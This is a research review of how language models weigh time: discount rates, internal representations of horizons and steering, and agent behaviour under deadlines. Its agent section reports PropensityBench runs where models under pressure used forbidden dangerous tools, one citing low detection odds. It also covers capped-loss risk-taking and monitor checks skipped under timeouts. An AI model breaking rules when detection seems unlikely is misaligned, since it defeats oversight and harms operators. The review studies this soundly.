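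How a study treats inconsistent answers also affects its findings. Ross and colleagues analysed only the three models that passed their competence test, and Mazeika and colleagues left models without a consistent curve out of their main analysis. Both choices are reasonable for describing a discount curve, since a model that answers at random has none, but they mean that the finding of hyperbolic discounting applies only to models that answer consistently. Tak and colleagues also reported the inconsistent models, which makes their models look worse. Fish and colleagues avoided the problem by publishing a reliability score next to each rate.

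Because of these differences, a single discount rate for "language models" would be misleading. Suppose the failed database migration costs the company $500,000, but only when an audit finds the missing records three years later. At Claude 4.5 Sonnet's rate, that loss counts as about $410,000 today. With *k* = 0.013, it counts as about $33,000, and an agent might decide that a three-hour backup isn't worth the time if the chance of failure is small.

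### Why harm differs from money

Discounting money makes sense because people can invest it. At 5% interest, $952 today becomes $1,000 in a year, so anyone who can earn that rate has good reason to want more than $1,000 later in exchange for $1,000 now. The same holds for a loss that money can compensate for. If the company invests $432,000 today at 5%, it can cover the $500,000 in three years.

If the missing records list patients' allergies, someone might die in three years because a doctor couldn't see them. Money invested today can't replace that life, and the death is just as bad in three years as it would be now. *On Consequentialism and Fairness* (2020) compares distance in time with distance in space. The philosopher Peter Singer argued that a life does not count for less because it is far away, and one could say the same of a life in the future. The paper cites the economist Tyler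 Cowen and the philosopher Derek Parfit on whether there is a good reason to discount moral value over time.

The article also concedes that discounting is hard to avoid, because the consequences of an action get harder to predict the further ahead they lie. This objection is about probability. A harm counts for *p* × *w* × *H*, where *p* is the chance that it happens, *w* is a weight that depends only on its date and *H* is how bad it would be. Someone can accept that *p* is lower for a distant harm, because a cure may turn up or the project may end, and still hold that *w* is always 1. A model that approves a plan because someone will probably repair the damage before it hurts anyone has made a forecast about *p*, which could be wrong. If it approves the plan even though the harm is certain, it has lowered *w* and so given less weight to people in the future.

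A delayed harm can also turn out larger than expected, as when a slow leak affects more people than anyone predicted. Difficulty in predicting a harm is therefore no reason to assume it will be small. *On Consequentialism and Fairness* adds that people who aren't born yet can't argue for their own interests, and suggests that this may give us more responsibility for them.

### How people respond to future suffering

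People seem to care less about future suffering even when they expect it to hurt as much. In *Intertemporal Empathy Decline*, Coleman and DeSteno had 399 people read about a woman named Mary who breaks her ankle while jogging in either 2022 or 2047. Those who read the 2047 version were less distressed (*d* = 0.23). They also rated Mary's pain slightly lower (*d* = 0.15), but that difference was not statistically significant.

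A second experiment, with 672 people, replaced the broken ankle with wheezing and a tight chest. Distress was again lower for the later date (*d* = 0.28), and expected pain again did not differ significantly (*d* = 0.14). In both experiments, the effect on distress was about three times as large as the effect of time on abstraction that Calderon and colleagues found. The comparison is loose because the dates in these experiments were 25 years apart rather than one year, and the questions did not involve abstract descriptions.

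Participants who had read about Mary in the future were less distressed, but they agreed more strongly that people born 25, 50 and 100 years from now matter as much as people alive today (an average of 4.33 versus 3.81 on a 7-point scale). Picturing one person's suffering in the future may have made future people in general seem more real.

Participants then said whether they would rather treat three people for a respiratory disease now or 300 people in 50 years. On a scale from 1 (definitely the three) to 7 (definitely the 300), the average was 3.20, so they leaned towards the three. Someone indifferent between these options would discount lives by about 9.6% a year, or have a *k* of about 0.0054 per day. This *k* is close to the lower rate in the worked example, under which 300 people in 50 years count as 3.25 people now. We can't infer that participants discounted lives at this rate, because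 they may have expected a cure within 50 years. Participants who had read about the future Mary leaned less towards the three.

In another experiment, people donated less to a charity that helps people in the future than to one of the same type that helps people now. Coleman and DeSteno attribute this to weaker empathy for people in the future. Prompting people to imagine future suffering more vividly reduced the gap in empathy. This may not work on models, since vivid wording had no more effect than paraphrasing on the small models that Hwang and colleagues tested.

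### Do models accept harm more readily when it is delayed?

A limited search found no experiment in which a model weighs the same deaths, injuries or damage at two different dates, or must trade the interests of future generations against those of people alive now. The claim that models approve harms more readily when they are far in the future therefore has no direct support.

A few studies come close to testing the question. *CogBench* (2024), a set of psychology experiments adapted for models, includes choices about delayed losses as well as delayed gains, but the losses are all money. *Right vs. Right* (2024) gave models ethical dilemmas between two defensible values, and the models favoured long-term over short-term interests in 83.69% of cases. This is some evidence against neglect of the future, but the options differ in more than timing, as they do in the time-framed dilemmas of Hwang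 and colleagues. Most writers also use "long-term interest" approvingly, so the phrase itself may have swayed the models. The leading models gave matching answers only 60% to 80% of the time when asked about the same dilemma in four ways.

Researchers can also ask models for their opinions directly. *Story Imprinting* (2026) includes a guide for scoring whether an answer endorses longtermism, the view that future people matter as much as present ones and that protecting the long-term future should be a high priority. A model could score highly on this measure and still approve a plan that harms people in 2050. Mazeika and colleagues found a similar gap between stated views and choices about lives in different countries. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, but Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny any such preference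 when asked directly.

If a model discounted lives at the same rate as money, its choice of whom to treat could depend on that rate. At Claude 4.5 Sonnet's 6.8% a year, 300 people in 50 years count as about 11 people now, so treating them would be better than treating the three. At Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 11.4%, they count as about 1.4, so treating the three would be better. There is no evidence that either model applies its rate for money to lives, and a model that has learned to treat all lives as equal might not discount them at all.

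If a model discounted harm as it discounts money, a later start date could make it more cautious. Suppose a shortcut brings $200,000 on the day a plan starts and causes $500,000 of damage three years later. With *k* = 0.005, the damage counts as $77,000 today, so the shortcut looks worthwhile if the plan starts immediately. If the plan starts in two years, the benefit counts as $43,000 and the damage as $49,000, so the shortcut no longer looks worthwhile. A hyperbolic discounter gives little weight to damage that comes long after the benefit, but delaying the start restores some of that weight relative to the benefit, because the three-year gap matters less when both are further away. An exponential discounter would make the same choice for both start dates.

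A direct test could adapt the method that Mazeika and colleagues used to compare countries. They asked a model to choose between outcomes such as different numbers of lives in two countries, and used many such choices to work out how many lives in one country it treated as equal to a life in the other. An experimenter could replace the countries with dates and ask the model to choose between ten deaths this year and twenty in 2050. The prompt would have to state that the chosen deaths are certain and that nobody can prevent them. Otherwise, the model might choose the later deaths only because they seem less likely to happen. The experimenter could then ask the model whether it would approve plans that cause deaths, and vary each plan's start date separately from the date of the deaths to see whether either delay changes its answer.

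## How a stated time horizon is represented and used by a model

A date in a prompt can affect a model's decision only if the model represents the date and then uses it to choose. Models represent time fairly well. They can judge how far apart two dates are, and researchers can read a stated time horizon, the future moment when a decision's results are judged, from a model's internal state. Using the horizon is harder for them. One small model represented horizons in order, from seconds to centuries, but still chose investments that would pay out years after the stated horizon.

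### How far away is 2035?

For *The Other Mind*, researchers asked 12 models to rate the similarity of every pair of years from 1525 to 2524. For most models, the best predictor of the ratings was a logarithmic distance from the present. For two years *i* and *j* on the same side of a reference year *R*, this distance is

*d*(*i*, *j*) = |log|*R* − *i*| − log|*R* − *j*||.

The researchers set *R* to 2025, so the distance between 2026 and 2035 is 2.30 and the distance between 2125 and 2134 is only 0.09, although both pairs are nine years apart. The pattern was clearest in larger models, and it changed when the prompt called the same figures "numbers" instead of "years". If shorter delays work in the same way, the difference between tomorrow and next year is much larger for a model than that between next year and the year after. An experiment on start dates should therefore include one very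 close to the present.

The researchers also found neurons that responded more strongly to a figure labelled as a year than to the same figure labelled as a number. In several models, especially the larger ones, these neurons were on average least active around a particular year and more active for years further in the past or future. Models that convert text into numerical representations also spaced years unevenly, so the pattern may come partly from how people write about different periods.

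A prompt can set the reference point to a year other than 2025. Zhang and Rayz (2025), in *Temporal Understanding under Deictic Frame of Reference*, tested whether models adjust to a stated present. They gave four models anonymised timelines from Wikipedia, stated the current time, and asked them to rate how close an event was to it. The ratings peaked sharply at the stated present and fell over the 50 years on either side, faster towards the future. Two of the models sometimes rated events more than 50 years away as very similar to the present.

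A stated date can therefore serve as "now", at least for events within a few decades. But the ratings were answers to a direct question about closeness, so a model could produce them by subtracting one year from another. They don't show that distance in time would affect a decision about something else.

How a model represents years does seem to matter for date calculations. *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bhatia, Isa and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on date problems in five languages, such as adding days to a date or converting between time zones. In languages with ample training text, the best predictor of accuracy was how closely a model's internal representations of years followed a straight line. In languages with little training text, whether the model's tokenizer split dates into meaningless fragments mattered more. These findings are correlations,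 so better training could be improving both the representations and the answers.

### Choosing money that arrives too late

In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested whether models use a time horizon when choosing between options. Each prompt offered either $20,000 in six months or between $100,000 and $500,000 in ten years. Most prompts also included an instruction to select the option with the greatest benefit for a stated horizon, which ranged from one month to 50 years. If the horizon is two years, only the $20,000 arrives in time.

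The researchers ran 960 prompts on each of 30 models, varying the order of the options, their labels and the description of the situation. They scored only the 288 prompts with a horizon of one, two or five years. They left out six months and ten years because a model could find the right answer just by picking the option with the matching date. They also left out one and three months, when neither payment arrives in time, and 20 and 50 years, when both do.

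The table shows how often four of the models chose the larger, later payment. The researchers later examined the internals of one of them, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-4B is an earlier version of that model.

| Time horizon | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 14% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 year | 55% | 47% | 0% | 0% |
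| 2 years | 82% | 50% | 0% | 1% |
| 5 years | 92% | 53% | 0% | 3% |
| 10 years | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50 years | 100% | 100% | 97% | 82% |

About half the time, Qwen3-4B-Instruct chose the payment that would come too late. It almost always picked the option listed first rather than guessing at random, so reversing the order of the options changed its answer in at least 94% of cases at these three horizons. The size of the later payment made hardly any difference.

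The earlier Qwen3-4B chose the later payment more often as the horizon grew from one year to five, even though the money could not arrive in time. It seemed to treat a longer horizon as a reason to prefer a longer-term option. This resembles the neglect of feasibility that construal-level theory predicts for distant plans. A simpler explanation is that the model picked the option whose date was closest to the horizon on a logarithmic scale. That could explain the five-year result, because five years is closer to ten years than to six months on that scale. But two years is slightly closer to six months, and the model still chose the later payment 82% of the time at that horizon.

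Only some frontier models, including the Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, chose correctly in 95% to 100% of the scored cases. Rios-Sialer and colleagues argue that the Claude models did so by following the rule "under ten years, take the short-term option", without reasoning about when the money would arrive. The evidence for this is weak, because a model that reasoned correctly about the dates would also switch at ten years, when the larger payment arrives. Moving that payment to year four would distinguish the two explanations, because with a five-year horizon a model following the rule would still take the $20,000, while a model that checked the dates would wait.

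The same researchers also measured how steeply models discount delayed money, and the result depended on the method. On a standard questionnaire with 27 fixed choices, the models' hyperbolic discount rates, *k*, were between 0.0016 and 0.0041 per day. The rate for an ordinary group of people was 0.013, three to eight times as high. The researchers then varied the later amount in each question until the model switched its choice. With this method, the median rate for Qwen3-4B was 0.018, above the human rate, and the mean was 0.076.

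The questionnaire thus implies that Qwen3-4B values $1,000 due in a year at about $523 today, while the median from the search implies about $132. When the model had to explain its choices first, it became even less flexible and changed its answer on only 10 of the 27 questions. In one case it chose $31 today over $620 in a week because the money would be available immediately. A low discount rate on the questionnaire therefore doesn't reliably predict how patient the same model will be when it plans.

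### Finding the horizon inside the model

Rios-Sialer and colleagues then looked for the parts of Qwen3-4B-Instruct that handle time. They began with probing, which means training a simple classifier to read a piece of information from a model's internal state. Their classifier had to distinguish short-term answers from long-term answers when neither contained words about time. For example, one question asked what an organisation should focus on. The short-term answer was "firefighting and troubleshooting", and the long-term answer was "culture-building and capability development".

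The probe was right about 80% of the time at the first of the model's 36 layers and 99.2% of the time at layer 26. When the researchers shuffled the labels, accuracy fell to about 50%, so the probe had found a real difference between the two kinds of answer. The high score at the first layer, before the model has done much processing, suggests that vocabulary alone is often enough to tell them apart.

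The researchers used activation patching to test whether the model uses information about the stated time horizon. They ran the model on two prompts, copied part of its internal state from one run into the other, and checked whether its choice changed. If copying one component's state transfers the choice, that component affects the decision.

In their worked example, the two prompts differed only in a sentence that set a time horizon of eight months. The model chose $20,000 in six months with that sentence and $500,000 in ten years without it. The researchers then copied the internal state from the run with the horizon into the run without it, one layer at a time. At layer 20 this barely affected the choice, but by layer 24 it switched the model's choice to the $20,000.

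They also tried the reverse, copying from the run without the horizon into the run with it. This was most disruptive at the words that stated the horizon, such as "8 months". Restoring the original choice worked best about 30 tokens (words or parts of words) later, where the answer begins. The model therefore seems to store the horizon at the words that state it and retrieve it when it starts to answer.

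Across 71 pairs of prompts, the most important component was the attention part of layer 24. Replacing it removed about 56% of the difference in preference between the two prompts. Attention moves information between positions in the text, so this fits the idea that the model retrieves the horizon. Layer 24 also mattered in a task without money that asked the model to classify a goal as short-term ("cook a warm dinner for the family") or long-term ("become a top chef in the city").

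Probes could also read from these layers whether a chain of mathematical reasoning contained an error, so the layers are not dedicated to tracking time. The researchers repeated the patching on nine Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and found that attention mattered most at a similar relative depth, around 60% to 70% of the way through the model. But patching a single attention layer restored about 90% of the original preference in the smallest models and only 18% to 30% in those with at least 4 billion parameters. The figures for the smallest models are unreliable because some of those models barely distinguished the two prompts before patching. Still, larger models may spread the computation over more components, which would make it harder to find or control.

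### From an ordered scale to a choice

Rios-Sialer and colleagues collected the model's internal states for 4,588 investment prompts, with horizons from one second to five centuries. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of states varies most. The states formed clusters ordered from seconds to centuries, so the model does more than distinguish near from far.

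Within the prompt, short horizons were at one end of this scale at some positions and at the opposite end at others. The scale's direction became stable only at the end of the user's message, where a few formatting tokens mark the switch to the model's reply. At the first of these tokens, the states clearly showed the horizon but not which option the model would choose. By the fourth, the states that led to the short-term option had separated from those that led to the long-term one. Attention in layers 18 to 24 appears to do most of the conversion from horizon to choice.

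The model thus reduces a range of horizons to a choice between two options just before it starts to write. This step could be where Qwen3-4B-Instruct goes wrong in the investment test, since its internal states distinguish a two-year horizon from a ten-year one, but its choice at two years depends on the order of the options. The researchers did not trace those errors, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

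The investment prompts also included an instruction to base the choice on the horizon. Someone who asks an agent to plan next year's database migration gives it a date but no such instruction. The model may represent that date equally well but not use it when deciding whether to include a backup. All the patching experiments with explicit horizons used one financial scenario, and nobody has repeated them with a start date mentioned in passing.

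### Pushing a model towards the near or the far

Steering changes a model's internal state while it writes. Rios-Sialer and colleagues averaged the states for long-term answers, subtracted the average for short-term answers, and added the resulting direction to the model's state at a chosen layer. This should push the model towards long-term answers, while subtracting the direction should have the opposite effect.

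Steering had its strongest effect at layer 22, where it made long-term answers about 3.4 times as likely relative to short-term ones, measured per token. The researchers also steered the model on 13 open questions. One asked how to advise a team facing a major challenge, and the unsteered answer emphasised communication and trust. The model wrote about resilience and shared purpose when steered towards the long term, and about immediate communication and deadlines when steered towards the short term. Stronger steering made the text incoherent.

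Steering worked poorly at layer 26, where the probe had been most accurate, and much better at layers 19 to 22. The model's decision may already be mostly determined by layer 26. Being able to monitor the horizon accurately at one layer therefore does not guarantee that steering at that layer can change the outcome.

Mráz and Shenk repeated the approach on Qwen3-32B, a model eight times as large, in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026). Shenk also worked on the earlier study. The two researchers built their direction from answers about plans, then tested it on a different kind of question, whether a user should take one sum now or another after a delay of between one hour and ten years. Without steering, the later sum had to be 2.67 times as large on average for the model to recommend waiting. Steering the model towards the short term raised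 this to 8.34, and steering it towards the long term lowered it to 1.12. Random directions of the same size had smaller and less consistent effects.

So in both the small model and the larger one, handling near and distant plans is connected to discounting money. However, the interventions were very strong, and the largest added a change 36% to 63% the size of the model's normal internal state. The words "next year" in a prompt may move the state much less, or in a different direction.

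Mráz and Shenk also steered the model while it planned trips lasting several days, with transport, meals, hotels and a budget. Moderate steering towards the long term increased the share of common-sense checks that the plans passed, and steering towards the short term reduced it. Very strong steering towards the long term also made the plans worse. The improvement from moderate steering is the opposite of what one would expect if long-term thinking made a planner neglect practical details, as construal-level theory suggests, but the researchers don't know which checks changed. Even without steering, the model satisfied so few of the harder constraints that the test provides little evidence about whether steering affects them.

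### Time, abstraction or urgency?

The main difficulty for construal-level theory is that the direction used for steering may not represent time alone. In the answers that define it, short-term options tend to be concrete and reactive, while long-term ones tend to be abstract and preventive. For example, "firefighting and troubleshooting" differs from "culture-building and capability development" at least as much in abstraction as in timing. Mráz and Shenk acknowledge this and add that their direction may also represent urgency.

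The examples already paired distant plans with abstract language, so a direction built from them would produce talk of resilience and shared purpose whether or not the model links the two by itself. Treating that talk as evidence that distance makes models think abstractly would therefore be circular. Urgency could also explain the short-term answers, since the push towards the short term introduced deadlines. Hwang and colleagues proposed urgency as the cause of the flips in FRAGILE.

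The ordered clusters also don't show that a model describes or plans distant events in more general terms. A calendar program stores dates in order without representing later ones more generally. A model could represent a migration as exactly 365 days away and still describe and plan it in the same detail as one that starts tomorrow.

Researchers could separate time from abstraction by building a direction for each in the model's internal state. They would build the abstraction direction from pairs of descriptions that have the same date but differ in abstraction, such as "protecting customers' records" and "copying files to a test server". They would then change only the start date of a plan and measure whether the model's internal state moved along the abstraction direction. If it did, they could cancel that movement and check whether the model's decision about the backup changed. A change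 would be evidence that the date had affected the decision by making the model represent the plan more abstractly. If the date affected the decision without moving the internal state along the abstraction direction, another process, such as urgency or discounting, would be a better explanation.

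## Agents given near deadlines

A near deadline can lead an agent to break a rule. It can also give the agent a good reason to take a risk it would otherwise avoid. Some models hardly respond to a near deadline. Researchers have reported each of these results, but most of their experiments changed other conditions besides the date.

### Pressure to use a forbidden tool

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gave agents a task and two tools that could complete it, one safe and one dangerous. The agent's instructions forbade the dangerous tool and described the damage it would do. The 979 scenarios covered cybersecurity, biological and chemical hazards, and AI systems that copy themselves or take control of resources. In one, an agent had to audit a company's encryption system, and the forbidden tool just cleared the audit's warning flags. The tools only simulated their actions,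 so no agent could do real damage.

The safe tool returned an error every time, and the agent learned that the fault lay in the system behind the tool, not in how the agent had used it. The agent could keep trying, give up or use the forbidden tool. It had up to 12 turns before the first of 12 messages pressing it to finish, and up to 12 more after each message. Each run used one of six kinds of pressure, such as a shortage of time, financial losses or talk of replacing the agent.

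Across 12 models, agents used the forbidden tool in an average of 18.6% of scenarios without pressure and 46.9% by the end of the pressure messages. The average was 46.4% under time pressure and ranged from 42.8% to 49.0% under the other five kinds of pressure. Rates varied far more between models than between kinds of pressure.

| Model | No pressure | Time pressure |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.2% | 12.6% |
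| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 15.9% |
| o4-mini | 7.8% | 16.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 4.9% | 20.1% |
| o3-mini | 15.6% | 28.7% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 44.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.9% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.5% | 67.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.6% | 67.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 57.8% | 68.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 80.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 81.8% |

Models that scored low without pressure did not always score low under it. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash had nearly the same score without pressure, but under time pressure Gemini used the forbidden tool five times as often as Claude. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may behave differently.

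The agents understood the rule. When Sehwag and colleagues asked the models directly whether they could use the forbidden tools, the models answered no in more than 99% of cases on average. But they relied heavily on the tool's name. Giving a forbidden tool a harmless-sounding name, with the same warnings, raised the overall average rate of forbidden tool use from 46.9% to 64.2%.

### How much of this was the deadline?

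These figures don't isolate the effect of the deadline, because every kind of pressure included one. In all six, the deadline went from more than six months away in the first message to less than an hour away in the last, while the senders went from automated systems to board members. All six also involved the broken tool, so their similar effects may be due to the deadline, the senior senders or the tool. The messages about time added warnings about the consequences of delay, calls for urgency, offers of extra resources and demands for more frequent progress reports.

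Agents under pressure also had many more chances to use the forbidden tool. A run counted as a failure if the agent used it even once, so the score could only rise as the messages continued. Suppose an agent has the same chance *p* of using the tool in each of the 13 stages, one without pressure and 12 with it. The chance that it does so at least once is

1 − (1 − *p*)¹³.

For GPT-4o, *p* was 0.047 without pressure, so the formula predicts 46.5%, almost exactly the 46.1% observed across all kinds of pressure. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, it predicts 39%, half of the observed 77.8%, so repetition alone can't explain that model's result. For the other ten models, it predicts more failures than occurred. The formula is crude because some scenarios are more tempting than others, but it shows that a large increase doesn't have to come from pressure. A run could also last 156 turns, long enough for an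 agent to lose track of a rule regardless of the deadline.

The closeness of the deadline does not seem to have mattered most, because failures did not become steadily more likely as it approached. In the average model, 35% of the harmful choices came before any message and 23% after the first, when the deadline was still more than six months away. Under 4% came after the last two messages, when it was less than an hour away. That last figure is low partly because most of the agents that were prone to fail had already done so. But even GPT-4o, which failed more gradually than most, showed no steady increase. Of its runs that had not yet failed, roughly 11% failed after the first message, 2% after the second and 5% after the eleventh. These figures combine all six kinds of pressure, so time pressure alone could follow a different pattern.

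In the run with the encryption audit, Gemini 2.0 Flash did mention the deadline. Over several messages, the deadline had moved from about seven weeks away to 96 hours away, while the stated chance of detecting unauthorised actions had fallen from 60% to about 9%. The model wrote that "the short-term pressure to complete the task is overwhelming" and cleared the flags. It also cited the low risk of detection and the failure of the safe tool, so the deadline was only one of the reasons it gave.

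A cleaner test would send two groups of agents the same messages from the same senders but let the deadline approach for only one group. It would also use a safe tool that works slowly, because a real deadline usually makes a safe procedure hard to fit in, like the three-hour backup before a database migration. The safe procedure in *PropensityBench* would have failed no matter how much time the agent had.

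### When a short horizon justifies a risk

An agent that takes more risk near the end of a task may be calculating correctly. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, show that this can happen when the agent's losses are capped. In their example, a player starts with $1 and chooses one of two coins in each round. The silver coin always pays $1. The gold coin is equally likely to win or lose $10. A player who runs out of money has to stop but doesn't owe the rest of the loss.

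Suppose only one round is left. The silver coin leaves the player with $2. The gold coin leaves $11 or nothing, an average of $5.50. If the player had to pay the full loss, the gold coin would leave $11 or a debt of $9, an average of $1, and the silver coin would be better. The cap is what makes the gamble worthwhile. With *b* dollars, up to $10, and one round left, the two coins are worth

gold: ½ · (*b* + 10)
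silver: *b* + 1

so gold is the better choice for anyone with less than $8.

With more rounds left, a player who goes broke also loses everything that later rounds would have brought in. Working backwards from the last round gives the best first move. In a three-round game, a player who starts with gold and wins has $11 and two rounds left, and the best choice is gold again. A second win gives $21, and a final silver coin makes it $22. A loss leaves $1, which is worth $5.50 in the last round. These two outcomes average $13.75, but the player wins the first round only half the time, so starting with gold is worth about $6.88. Starting with silver gives $2 with two rounds left, which is worth $6.50 at best.

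In a ten-round game, a player who takes silver every time finishes with $11. A player who starts with gold and wins can finish with $20 by taking silver in the other nine rounds, but half the time the game ends immediately, so the average is $10. The table shows the average final amount for a player who makes the best choices after the first round.

| Rounds in the game | Silver first | Gold first |
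|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.00 | $5.50 |
| 3 | $6.50 | $6.88 |
| 10 | $11.00 | $10.00 |

Jarne Ornia and colleagues described the game to five models and asked for their first choice. Three reasoning models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3) chose gold with three rounds and silver with ten, the best choices according to the calculation. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which don't reason before they answer, chose silver both times. When the prompt told the reasoning models to answer quickly and not to think, they also chose silver in the three-round game. This instruction made them more cautious, probably because they no longer worked out what the cap was worth.

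The researchers present these results as qualitative, and one of the published answers is another reason to interpret them cautiously. Gemini 2.5 Pro calculated that a player who lost would end with nothing in its answer for three rounds, but charged the player the full $10 in its answer for ten. If it had charged the full $10 in both, silver would have been the better choice for three rounds too. Its change of coin therefore came at least partly from interpreting the rules differently, which was easy to do because the prompt didn't state who would cover any loss beyond the player's money.

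A cap on losses becomes dangerous when it protects the agent but not the people it works for. Suppose a company scores its migration agent only on whether the new database is live by six o'clock, and gives it zero for any kind of failure. If the agent is running late, skipping the backup can only improve its expected score, while the company bears the risk of losing its records. A harsher penalty would not help if the agent never bears it. In the last round of the coin game, for example, gold would still be worth $5.50 if the possible loss were $1,000. Jarne Ornia and colleagues conclude that the reward for a safe alternative has to rise instead. The company could, for instance, give its migration agent credit for postponing the job.

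Construal-level theory predicts the opposite shift for gambles, towards a small but likely prize when the gamble is near. But the coin game doesn't test that prediction, because both versions start immediately and differ only in how long they last.

### Deadlines that models fail to act on

An agent can also be told about a time limit and not act on it, as when models chose investments due to pay out after the stated horizon. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had two copies of a model negotiate seven points of a job offer, including salary, start date and location, within 240, 300 or 360 seconds. The limits ran in real time, with a delay added for each message to imitate the pace of speech. In one version, the agents were told the limit only at the start and had no clock. In the other, every message also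 stated how many seconds were left.

GPT-5.1-chat-latest closed 4% of deals when the prompt stated the time limit once and 32% with the countdown. The offers were about equally good in both versions, but the odds that an agent would accept one were six times as high with the countdown. When the limit was five to nine turns instead of a number of seconds, the model closed at least 98% of deals. It could therefore negotiate under a tight limit, but it did not adjust to the passing seconds.

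A vaguer reminder worked even better than the countdown in the one model on which Sehgal and colleagues tested it. With each message, the agents read that the deadline was approaching and they should act urgently, but not how much time was left. Repeating the original time limit in every message helped two models a little and did not help a third.

| Deals closed | GPT-5-mini | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1-chat-latest |
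|---|---|---|---|
| Limit stated once | 19.0% | 40.0% | 2.3% |
| Limit repeated | 16.3% | 47.3% | 6.7% |
| Countdown | 28.0% | 68.0% | 23.0% |

Telling the models to estimate the remaining time themselves had mixed results. In a separate batch, it raised GPT-5.1-chat-latest's deal closure rate from 1.7% to 35.7%, a larger increase than the countdown produced, but slightly lowered GPT-5-mini's. The countdown was also unreliable, making a statistically significant difference in only five of the ten model configurations in the main experiment.

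Part of the failure was missing information, since an agent without a clock can hardly detect that 40 seconds are left. But the reminder to act with urgency helped even though it didn't supply that information. Pushing GPT-5.1-chat-latest to accept a reasonable offer seems to have mattered more than giving it the exact time.

Urgency was useful here because accepting a decent offer was the right response. It could be harmful where the quickest way to finish is to break a rule. The negotiators had one rule that urgency might have led them to break, which was never to reveal how many points each outcome was worth to them. Searching the transcripts for breaches would show whether the reminder that closed the most deals also led to more breaches.

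*MortalMATH* (Lanzeray, Meilliez and colleagues, 2026) varied the urgency of the user's situation rather than that of the task. It combined 10 algebra problems with 15 situations, from sitting in a noisy airport to falling with a failed parachute. In each of the 150 prompts, the user described the situation and then asked for help with the problem.

Llama 3.1 8B declined to solve the algebra problem in close to 80% of the most urgent cases. Qwen3-32B and GPT-4.1-nano almost never declined, and more than 90% of their answers were correct even at the highest level of urgency. Some models spent 10 to 15 seconds on the problem. Qwen began solving the polynomial when a user reported a numb face and a smell of burnt toast, which many people take as signs of a stroke.

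Lanzeray and colleagues suspect that training on problems with checkable answers teaches reasoning models to finish a solvable problem and never to stop. Their comparison can't establish this because the models differ in many other ways. They also count the GPT-4.1 models as reasoning models, but Sehgal and colleagues classify GPT-4.1 as a model that doesn't reason first.

The measure of refusal is also narrow. A reply counts as a refusal only if it has no final answer in the usual format, so a model that told the user to call an ambulance and then solved the problem would not count as refusing. Some replies from Claude and Gemini did this. It is unclear what a chatbot should do for someone in freefall. The prompts about a stroke or an overdose are better evidence, because a quick warning could save the user.

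Lanzeray and colleagues then added a system prompt that told the models to put user safety above everything else, so carrying on with the algebra now also broke an explicit rule. Llama and Gemini declined more often, but Qwen's behaviour hardly changed.

### Stated and enforced deadlines

A deadline in a prompt only gives the agent information unless missing it has a consequence. *PropensityBench* shortened the stated deadline from six months to less than an hour within one run, but nothing happened when the deadline arrived. The negotiations, by contrast, ended when time ran out.

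Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026), in *Late but Valuable*, compared the effects of stating a deadline and enforcing it. In most of their experiments, Claude Haiku 5.5 decided whether to accept or reject samples in a simulated laboratory. If its answer came too late, the system rejected the sample. Accepting a good sample earned about 1 point, accepting a bad one lost about 1 point, and rejecting a sample earned about zero. The model either answered directly or reasoned first.

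With 60 seconds for each decision, reasoning first gained 0.123 points more than answering directly. With 2.1 seconds, the advantage was only 0.005 points, and just 54.5% of the reasoned answers arrived in time. The model received a different prompt and wrote new answers for each deadline, so it could also have decided differently when it had less time. The researchers therefore collected new answers to prompts that all allowed 60 seconds and checked which would have met a 2.1-second limit. The reasoned answers that came too late would have gained 0.25 points on average, compared with 0.05 for those that arrived in time, so enforcing the shorter limit discarded the more valuable answers even though the model's writing was unchanged.

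Stating the true deadline made much less difference. In a later comparison, prompts gave Haiku and the larger Claude Opus 5.5 either the actual deadline or 60 seconds. The value of the decisions changed by an estimated 0.02 points at most, although the effect could be almost 0.05.

A deadline can therefore weaken a safeguard even if the agent ignores it. Suppose a second model checks the migration agent's commands and needs eight seconds for a difficult one, but the system waits only five. The difficult commands, which most need checking, would then be the most likely to go unchecked. If the system holds a command until the check arrives, the company loses some time, but if it runs the command anyway, the company may lose its records. When Barazandeh and colleagues rescored the same answers as if the system accepted every sample whose answer was late, late answers similarly became far more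 harmful.

### Urgency is not the same as nearness

Construal-level theory is about how near an event is, whereas urgency depends on spare time, which is the time until the deadline minus the time the work takes. A three-year project due in two years is therefore urgent, while a ten-minute job due tomorrow isn't. Nearness and urgency usually go together, because moving a deadline closer leaves less spare time for the same work. Trope and Liberman separated them by using course assignments with the same working time for both start dates.

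The results from agents suggest that urgency can affect a model even when the deadline is no nearer. Agents closed more deals when reminded to act with urgency than when given an exact countdown to the deadline. In *PropensityBench*, many agents gave in to the first message, when the deadline was more than six months away. Hwang and colleagues also favoured urgency as the explanation when words like "immediately" changed their models' decisions.

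Construal-level theory can explain rule-breaking under a near deadline only if the agent treats the rule as a principle, whose influence can be weakened by the circumstances of a near task. A broken tool and an impatient director are such circumstances. But they could tempt an agent just as much if the task were due next year, so the increase in rule-breaking in *PropensityBench* doesn't favour the theory over urgency as an explanation. If the agent treats the rule as a practical detail, the increase is evidence against the theory.

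*MortalMATH* also fits the theory poorly. The emergencies were happening as the user wrote, so their details should have stood out, but several models focused on the algebra instead.

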